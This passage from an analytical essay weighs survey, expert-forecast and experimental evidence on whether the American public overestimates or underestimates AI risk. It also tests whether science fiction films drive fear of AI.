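| 80 say 5%, 20 say 30% | 10% | 5% |

In the third row, the average is too high even though 90 people are exactly right. Krueger and Funder cite a real example in which researchers asked people to compare others with the average. Most participants recognized that people are average on average, but nearly all of those who got it wrong erred in the same direction. As a result, the group appeared to have a bias that most of its members did not share.

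In the last row, the average estimate is exactly right, but every individual estimate is wrong. Pinker could find 20 people who overestimate the risk, and PauseAI could find 80 who underestimate it. These errors cancel in the average but would not cancel in a vote. A law would lose by 80 votes to 20 if people supported it only when they put the risk at 10% or more.

### Critch's list of replicated biases

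Andrew Critch tried to avoid the first of these problems by choosing biases that had held up in repeated experiments. The 2018 draft applied them mainly to developers who might deploy a dangerous system because they trusted their intuition about it. It listed scope insensitivity, optimism bias, the illusion of control (expecting more success than the facts justify), escalation of commitment (closely related to the sunk cost fallacy), and the mere-exposure effect (coming to like something as one gets used to it).

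The biases Critch chose are backed by a lot of research, including a review of 208 experiments on mere exposure. But that review dates from 1989, and published successes are weaker evidence than they seem if failed experiments went unpublished. The case for applying escalation of commitment is the strongest, because researchers have observed it in software teams that stuck with failing approaches. Optimism bias also fits developers better than the public, because a developer can believe that their own system is safer than a rival's.

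We can't infer from successful replications how strongly any of these biases affects AI developers, or whether colleagues and safety tests correct them. We can infer even less about the public, who are not deciding whether to release a model. Critch also set aside overestimates of risk because they did not seem to be holding back AI development, and acknowledged that scope insensitivity could push estimates either way. We therefore can't use the list to determine whether people's errors add up to too much or too little concern. We also can't use it to determine whether a particular person is biased. An engineer who has used a model every day for a year may trust it because it is familiar, or because it has behaved well.

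## What surveys show about public concern over AI

More Americans have a negative view of AI than a positive one, however pollsters word the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly selected respondents. Polls of volunteers can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but the Pew Research Center found 3% when it put the same question to a random sample.

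### The state of opinion in late 2026

Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned each year.

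| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |

Public concern about AI jumped after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and its overall level has been steady since. But people under 30 have become more worried since 2023, while people aged 50 to 64 have become less worried. An inborn fear of intelligent machines, or any other cause that affects everyone alike, can't explain these opposite changes.

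Later polls look similar. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes an online poll of 1,277 adults in September, in which 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one. The "new high" was a rise from 36% in August, which could be chance given the 3-point margin of error. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also from September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

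Chapman University asks Americans each year how afraid they are of a long list of things. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that AI entered the top ten for the first time this year, with "harming the political process" third and "hurting the economy" seventh. Some of this rise may come from changes to the list. In *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), the only fear listed under artificial intelligence was that it would replace people in the workforce. That fear ranked 17th in Chapman's 2025 results, with 49.2% afraid or very afraid, and was still outside the top ten this year.

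Gallup and Microsoft, which sells AI products, surveyed adults in 37 countries. In all but the United States, Egypt and Palestine, more adults reported positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, suggested that people who already live with a lot of worry or stress may carry it over to AI.

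### How the question changes the answer

Polls on whether AI could end humanity have produced figures from 27% to 73%. The highest figure, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran in May and June. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Politico surveyed more than 2,000 adults in September. YouGov asked about technology in general.

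| Pollster | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov | They are concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| Politico | There is at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | about 67% |
| Quinnipiac | They are concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |

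Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could truthfully tell The Argument that it isn't likely and tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned. The word "moderate" doesn't stand for a particular number either. In the study by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of extinction from all causes within a century at 5%, which some people may call moderate.

Far fewer people were concerned in YouGov's poll than in Quinnipiac's, even though YouGov asked about every technology, including AI, and Quinnipiac asked only about AI. "Will cause" is a stronger claim than "could potentially threaten", which may explain much of the difference. The polls also used different samples, and Quinnipiac published its results after weeks of news about Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so we can't attribute the whole gap to wording. Still, commentators can quote 73% to argue that the public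 is alarmed or 27% to argue that it is calm.

Support for regulation is higher than any of these figures. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When it offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause. In the Reuters poll, 55% said a slowdown would be good and 13% said it would be bad. In October, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

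AI ranks much lower when people have to choose between it and other problems. Only 6% of voters polled by The Argument named it as one of their top two issues. Chapman's respondents could report any number of fears, while The Argument's could pick only two issues, so AI can rank near the top of one list and near the bottom of the other without any change in how people feel.

### Agreement and invented answers

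Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call *agreement bias* or acquiescence. A poll that asks only whether people agree that AI is dangerous will therefore exaggerate fear, and one that asks only whether they agree that it is safe will exaggerate calm. Pollsters can avoid this by making people choose between two opposed statements. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May poll that did this. In it, 64% expected AI to undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks, and 36% expected it to help us find greater purpose by freeing us from routine ones.

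The negative majority therefore doesn't depend on people's readiness to agree. But we can't use this poll to measure how much agreement bias adds to other results, because that would require giving some respondents only one of the statements. It is also unclear whom the poll represents, since Rainie and Anderson describe the respondents both as American adults and as adult users of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

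Forced-choice questions can hide mixed feelings. Before its global study, Gallup tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. One question asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried about the future. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) quotes an Indian participant who answered that she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Many others also had mixed feelings, so Gallup switched to separate yes-or-no questions about each emotion.

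Some Americans are also both concerned and excited about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, found that 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% were both. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* sorts people into groups, which suits such opinions better than a single scale from fear to enthusiasm.

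Gallup's interviewers also found that people usually took "AI" to mean chatbots. Someone who says AI doesn't worry them may be thinking of ChatGPT, while Hubinger's warning is about systems that don't exist yet.

People may also make up an answer on the spot because an interviewer has asked for one. If everyone did this at random, a person's answers would not predict the ones they gave a few months later. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,241 Americans twice, about four months apart, and reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The correlation between people's two answers was 0.64 for how AI will affect the United States over the next ten years and 0.55 for whether they support new data centers nearby.

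These correlations are stronger than they may look, since even people's reports of how often they themselves use AI had a correlation of only 0.66. Most people therefore seem to have a real, though not firm, opinion about the overall effect of AI. However, the figure of 0.64 leaves out anyone who was unsure in either interview. The survey also didn't ask about extinction, which people have probably thought about less, so their answers on it may be less stable.

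### Are users less afraid?

Both bias diagnoses can predict that people who use AI often will be less afraid of it. If films cause the fear, people with no experience of real AI should be the most frightened. If familiarity makes people complacent, as Critch's mention of the mere-exposure effect suggests, people who use AI every day should be the calmest. A finding that users worry less would therefore not favor either diagnosis.

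Chapman and Gallup both found that frequent AI users worry less. Annenberg's survey of 1,320 adults in June and July shows that this depends on the topic. The table gives percentages for people who had not used AI in the past month, had used it up to "a few times", or had used it more.

| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the United States | 54 | 40 | 29 |
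| AI will be bad for jobs | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| AI will be good for education and skills | 14 | 23 | 44 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71 | 70 | 63 |

Heavy users of AI are much more hopeful than others about its overall effect but just as worried about jobs and privacy. If using AI had relieved a general fear of it or made them generally complacent, we would expect them to worry less about jobs and privacy too. Instead, they seem to see more benefits, such as help with learning, and to weigh these against much the same harms.

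In Quinnipiac's March survey, by contrast, half of the people who felt they knew "a great deal" about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. Feeling knowledgeable about AI isn't the same as using it, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of AI comes from ignorance.

Diego-Rosell told Gault that Gallup doesn't know whether experience makes people comfortable with AI or whether people who already trust it are more willing to use it. Wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more worried, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", but comparing countries can't settle the question because the worried people in those countries may not be the users.

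### My job and everyone else's

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said people find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to imagine losing out themselves.

Workers can be right to expect both that AI will reduce the number of jobs and that they will keep their own, even though the combination looks like optimism bias. If AI were going to eliminate 15 out of every 100 jobs, all 100 workers would be right to expect fewer jobs, and 85 would be right to expect to keep theirs. To find a bias, pollsters would have to ask workers how likely they are to lose their jobs and compare the average answer with the share of jobs those workers expect to disappear.

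The gap also shrinks when the question covers smaller losses. Annenberg asked in February and March whether people were worried about losing their job or having their hours reduced because of AI. Of all adults, 29% were worried, but 30% weren't working, so about 41% of workers were worried. The share of employed people who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about their own jobs also rose, from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026.

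People outside the United States also tend to be more hopeful for themselves than for their country. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 25 of Gallup's 37 countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, while majorities in only 18 expected it to be good for their country. People may be too optimistic about themselves, or they may judge their own lives by their experience with chatbots and their country by the news. One British participant in Gallup's interviews was not personally worried but feared for people early in their careers. That view would be reasonable for an older worker if AI mostly replaces junior staff.

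### Present harms and extinction

More people worry about harms they can already see than about extinction. YouGov found that 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. About half as many were concerned that it would end the human race. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents doing so on their own.

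The public ranks other concerns about AI above uncontrollable catastrophes. If dread were driving opinion, we would expect those catastrophes to come first. Still, many respondents to an international poll described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety (GZERO Media, 2026).

This ranking may reflect how likely people think each harm is, although PauseAI could take it as a sign that extinction feels too remote to trouble them. A woman whose bank has already leaked her data might put the chance of another leak at 90% and the chance of extinction at 5%, so she would naturally think about leaks more often. These polls also count how many people are concerned, not how strongly, so the 41% who are concerned about the end of the human race may worry about it more than the 83% worry about privacy.

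### Does the public look alarmed or complacent?

The best evidence of public alarm is that 17% of Politico's respondents were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity. Few experts would be almost certain that it *will*, but the question was whether it *could*. A few careless answers can also inflate a small percentage.

Pinker's account suggests that frightening stories should move opinion, and September 2026 was a rough test. Coxon's post spread widely, and 69% of people in the Reuters poll said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and greater oversight. Yet the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. People evidently don't revise their overall view of AI after each frightening headline. They may still have become more afraid of extinction specifically,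 which Quinnipiac's question about daily life wouldn't show.

Support for regulation doesn't fit well with either overreaction or underreaction. If the two polls describe the same public, and 86% want safety standards while 27% think extinction is likely, then at least 59% want standards without thinking extinction is likely. Most heavy users of AI also want more regulation. People can reasonably want protection against something they don't expect to happen, as they do when they buy fire insurance.

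The Argument's poll offers the strongest evidence for complacency. Of the 27% of voters who thought AI was likely to cause extinction, nearly all (25% of the whole sample) left it out of their top two issues. Only about 7% of the voters who expected extinction named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else, so expecting extinction made almost no difference to whether a voter considered AI a leading issue.

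Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain's explanation is close to Wiggins's view that people feel too little about abstract risks. But voters may also leave problems out of their top issues because they doubt any politician can solve them, and some may have called extinction likely without thinking about it enough to really believe it. Pollsters could check whether people hold the belief by asking them again a few months later. Anyone who twice called extinction likely, thought that governments could prevent it and still left AI out of their top two issues would be a good example of what PauseAI describes.

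## Expert estimates and scored forecasts as a standard for the right reaction

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. To judge whether that is too many or too few, we need a standard, and commentators often turn first to experts.

### What AI researchers expect

A widely quoted 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled the field since 2016, asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers, so commentators can make the same researchers look calm or alarmed by choosing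 which figure to quote. Both figures include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

AI Impacts emailed 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 researchers (15%) responded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' suspicion that the survey leans towards alarm, which could happen if worried researchers were keener to answer. If 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and such researchers were twice as likely to respond as their colleagues, the share among all the researchers contacted would be 25%, which is lower but not negligible. Some samples are far more skewed. People who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly reworded version of the question beforehand, and their median answer was around 50%.

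AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to critics by noting that its survey asked about outcomes like extinction in four different ways, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. Small changes in wording therefore produced similar results. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, and concludes that for most of them it was not an existential threat. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation.

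*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This result measures their opinion about policy rather than their estimate of the risk.

Some researchers give much higher estimates than 5%, but they are often answering different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with Williams but was 90% sure that a slowdown would come and remove the danger could put the overall risk at only 7%.

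*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how language models answered the 2023 question. Their answers aren't an independent standard, because the models learned from what people had written about the risk.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to experts and to *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars over short periods. In its 2022 tournament, reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

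The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

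| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median member of the public gave a 35% chance that AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. By the experts' standard, the public underestimates the risk of this smaller kind of disaster. However, Coleman and colleagues found hardly any such gap for extinction from all causes.

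MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These estimates are much higher than LEAP's 1% by 2030, but the experts were considering risks such as fraud and discrimination as well as weapons, so "catastrophic" presumably included harms much smaller than the deaths of 800 million people.

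### How well forecasters have done

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but many forecasts of AI progress can already be scored. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says it would have been reasonable to assume that whatever they expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

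| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd, who was more bullish than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |
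| No large effects on GDP or employment yet | Most forecasters, including Todd | Correct |

Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. They found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later revised that figure to about 75%.

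Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from another group, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Their median forecasts were about right for most benchmarks related to AI research. People alarmed about AI therefore don't always exaggerate what it will soon be able to do.

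### Why progress is only one part of the risk

Todd's comparison should worry anyone who is calm because they expect AI to stay weak. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, which also depends on whether powerful AI would do something disastrous and whether people could stop it.

You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent* reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the levels AI actually reached on four benchmarks, while the experts gave 24.6%. This is not enough reason to discount the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction, because someone can expect too little progress and still be right about how dangerous a given system would be.

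We can use LEAP's two scenarios to work out how much a surprise about progress should change someone's estimate of the risk. If we assume for simplicity that no other scenario is possible:

risk = chance of rapid progress × risk if rapid + chance of slow progress × risk if slow

The figure used here for the chance of rapid progress has to be made up. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert put the chance at 23%, but the experts had been forecasting other panellists' views, and the institute corrected the error.

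Suppose a woman accepts the median expert's figures for 2100, a 10% risk with rapid progress and a 2% risk without it. She used to give rapid progress a 20% chance, so her estimate of the risk was 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%). After reading about the past 18 months, she raises that chance to 60%, and her estimate rises to 6.8%.

Now suppose a man thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller in both scenarios, because he expects people to keep control of even very capable AI. If he changes his mind about progress as she did, his estimate rises from 0.036% to 0.068%. The news nearly doubles both estimates, but hers is still a hundred times his.

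Real forecasters disagree in a similar way. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI and sceptics, and looked for events before 2030 that might bring their views closer. The median pair differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers expected that learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points.

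### How much precaution is justified?

People who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can still disagree about what to do, because that also depends on what precautions cost and how well they work. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, and that society is willing to spend up to $1 million to save a life. Preventing the catastrophe for certain would then be worth $800 trillion. Suppose governments can also choose one of these policies:

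- *Safety testing* costs $0.05 trillion and removes 10% of the risk.
- *A slowdown* costs $1 trillion and removes 30% of the risk.
- *A long ban* costs $30 trillion and removes 80% of the risk.

All of these figures are invented, and the costs include the benefits people lose by getting better AI later. The net benefit of a policy is:

net benefit = probability × share of risk removed × $800 trillion − cost

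The table shows the result in trillions of dollars.

| Policy | Risk is 0.1% | Risk is 1% | Risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | +0.03 | +0.75 | +7.95 |
| Slowdown | −0.76 | +1.40 | +23.00 |
| Long ban | −29.36 | −23.60 | +34.00 |

If safety testing were the best response to a 0.1% risk, a slowdown to a 1% risk, and a long ban to a 10% risk, the same public demand for a slowdown would be an overreaction at 0.1%, correct at 1%, and an underreaction at 10%. LEAP's median expert puts the risk at 2% under slow progress, which would justify a slowdown in this example, and at 10% under rapid progress, which would justify a ban, so these estimates don't settle which response is right.

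The other assumptions can matter just as much. If society would spend only $100,000 to save a life, a slowdown would be the best policy even at a risk of 10%. If a ban drove developers to other countries and removed 30% of the risk instead of 80%, it would be worse than doing nothing. Someone who shares Parfit's view of extinction could reasonably support a ban at a much lower probability of extinction.

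### What we can judge without knowing the risk

Some mistakes are visible whatever the true risk is. If someone puts the risk at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and expects progress somewhere between the two, their overall estimate should not be 15%.

Experts make mistakes of this kind too. In the 2023 survey, researchers' median estimate was that AI had an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers gave substantially different answers when asked about "full automation", although machines that can do every task better should also be able to do every job.

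We can also compare people's estimates with the limits they set for themselves. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that 61% of the people it surveyed who work in national security put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above their own limit for pushing on to maintain American leadership in AI. Any of them who still want to push on are contradicting themselves, whether or not a catastrophe is likely.

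People can also ignore evidence. A researcher who expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2054, and who hasn't changed any of their forecasts since OpenAI published its solution, should explain why. Todd, by contrast, worked out why the early forecasts had underestimated the pace of progress, and made more accurate ones from the end of 2025.

But the woman who puts the risk at 6.8% and the man who puts it at 0.068% would pass all these tests. Their estimates are coherent, and both changed their minds when AI progressed faster than they expected. At least one must be badly wrong, but we can't tell which from their answers. To find out, we would have to examine their reasons for thinking people will or won't be able to control very capable AI.

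## Studies of whether science fiction makes people fear AI

Some people may think AI will escape human control because they have seen it happen in a film. If films cause fear of AI, seeing menacing images from them should make people more negative about it, and people who watch a lot of science fiction should be more afraid than similar people who don't. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly before ChatGPT's release.

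### Pictures of the Terminator

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, describe an experiment with 1,936 American adults. Participants read a definition of AI, and the researchers randomly assigned them to read a hopeful text, a fearful text, both or neither. The hopeful text said that AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. The fearful text said that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". The researchers also randomly assigned participants to see either no pictures or pictures of Apple's and Amazon's voice assistants, two personal robots, or the killer machines from the *Terminator* films and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*.

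Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly for it).

| What people saw | Average support |
|---|---|
| No text | 2.50 |
| Hopeful text | 2.59 |
| Fearful text | 2.41 |
| Both texts | 2.55 |
| Hopeful text with voice assistants | 2.70 |
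| Fearful text with film machines | 2.22 |

The pictures made no significant difference by themselves. Support for AI differed by 0.17 standard deviations between people who read the hopeful text and people who read the fearful one, but neither group differed significantly from people who read no text. Support was lowest among people who saw the fearful text with pictures of the film machines, though even they slightly supported AI on average.

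The 0.48-point gap between the last two rows is less impressive than it looks, because these are the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each. Even if the texts and pictures had no effect, chance would typically separate the highest and lowest groups by about 0.3 points. The result is probably not due to chance alone, because the text and pictures matched in both of these groups. A menacing picture may strengthen a frightening message without frightening people by itself.

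Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision. They report in Good Authority, a political science website, that calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition to them. Asking people beforehand which science fiction films and series they had seen also made no overall difference. Heavy viewers of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they answered the questions about films first. But few people gave science fiction as a reason for their fears. Carpenter concludes in a blog post that people fear killer robots because the weapons are scary, not because of the name.

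### From an effect size to a share of the public

An effect of 0.17 standard deviations is hard to picture, but we can convert it into a share of the public. Suppose that people's opinions of AI form a bell curve, and that films move everyone's opinion by *d* standard deviations in the negative direction. The share of people with a negative opinion then becomes:

new share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old share) + d)

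Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above the average, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. If the old share is 50%, Φ⁻¹ is 0, so an effect of 0.17 raises the share to Φ(0.17), or about 57%. If only half the public sees the films, the share rises half as much, to between 53% and 54%.

| Negative before the films | If everyone sees them | If half the public sees them |
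|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 12% |
| 27% | 33% | 30% |
| 50% | 57% | 53% |

In Pew's June survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. If films caused half of those people to feel that way, they raised the share from 26% to 52%. That would take an effect of 0.69 standard deviations, about four times the difference in effect between the hopeful and fearful texts.

An experiment with one brief exposure can't rule out an effect that large. Four films would produce it if each had an effect of 0.17 and the effects added up without fading. To test this, Bingaman and his colleagues would have needed to expose people repeatedly and question them again later, and they acknowledge that they did neither. Most of the people who saw no pictures had probably known about the Terminator for years, so the experiment tested whether a reminder changes opinions. Decades of films could have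 made all 16 groups more negative before it began.

### Do science fiction fans fear AI more?

Surveys can capture years of viewing. The University of Delaware reported that, in the survey that contained Bingaman's experiment, 67% of people who often watched science fiction favored doing more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. We would expect the opposite if films turned people against AI.

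But people choose what they watch, and those who like technology may choose science fiction. Suppose that 75% of technology enthusiasts and 50% of everyone else favor developing AI, whatever they watch. If 68% of frequent viewers are enthusiasts, but only 20% of non-viewers are, then 67% of frequent viewers and 55% of non-viewers will favor developing AI, even though films have changed nobody's mind. If films had instead turned 5% of frequent viewers from favoring AI to opposing it, 62% would still favor it, a higher share than among non-viewers.

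*Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011) has the same problem. The researchers asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen. People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes towards robots (a correlation of −0.28), whether the robots in them were friendly or hostile. But the researchers recruited nearly half of the participants at a London screening of *Blade Runner*, and they acknowledge that science fiction fans may already be interested in technology.

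The best survey evidence that films cause fear comes from Liang and Lee, who questioned 1,541 American adults in 2015. According to *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of the research, Liang and Lee found that people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after adjusting for demographic differences. Asking about fear tests the claim better than asking about support, because someone can be afraid of AI and still want companies to develop it. However, people who are already afraid may be drawn to films about their fears, and a single survey can't show which came first.

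In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,205 of the Delaware participants again after six months. After controlling for education, politics, interest in technology news and other differences between people, they found that science fiction viewing predicted neither support for AI in March 2020 nor the change in support by the autumn. A lasting enthusiasm for technology shouldn't distort the result for change much, because it would already have affected the March answers. For the same reason, measuring change would miss any effect that films had years earlier.

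The effect of science fiction films may depend on what else people read and how often they talk about technology. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans were more supportive of AI than non-viewers. But fans who often talked about technology were less supportive than fans who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that films about menacing AI may give people more to talk about than films about friendly AI. These effects were statistically significant, but together they explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's support.

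The survey also asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, so it tests availability more directly. About 11% of people mentioned science fiction, and only 35 of the 1,936 named the Terminator or Skynet, the computer system that attacks humanity in those films. Almost half gave general answers such as "robots" or "computers", though some may have been picturing robots from films. With other differences held constant, people who mentioned science fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else. Those who mentioned dangers, such as surveillance or job losses, supported it less, but frequent science fiction viewers were no more likely than others to mention dangers.

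### Watching a whole film

A feature film might affect people more than a picture does. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 56 students either *Robot and Frank*, about an aging jewel thief and his helpful robot, or a film without robots. Those who watched *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what robots could do for old people, but they were not reliably more willing to use one, either immediately or two weeks later. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a change of half a point on its five-point scale. Appel and colleagues say that a film about dangerous technology might have had a more negative effect.

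Pintér describes another study, by Kumar and Rukmini, in which 128 engineering students watched science fiction films and read an article about humans and robots. Afterward, nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. Since the study didn't report what the students thought beforehand, we can't tell whether the films changed anyone's mind.

Experiments on other topics show that stories and simulations can change opinions. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The fiction did not reduce their trust in politics, although many people had expected it to.

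In *The As-If Machine* (2026), researchers used AI to give people personalized simulations of distant risks. Compared with a written scenario, the simulation shifted attitudes to satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations, enough to raise a 50% share to 71%, but attitudes to science funding by only 0.16. This is possibly because people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. If so, a frightening film about AI may change fewer minds now than it would have in 2020, when 72% of Americans had heard little or nothing about AI.

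Pintér found few experiments on fiction and AI, and no studies of long-term effects. Pinker's claim is about probability, but none of the experiments described here asked people how likely an AI catastrophe was. Researchers could test his claim by randomly assigning people to watch *The Terminator* or another thriller, then asking them for that estimate afterward and again a year later.

### Imagining a disaster and expecting one

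Pinker's explanation requires people to find an AI disaster easy to imagine and to think it likely for that reason. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half before the release of ChatGPT and half after, leaving out students of science and engineering. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what they really expected.

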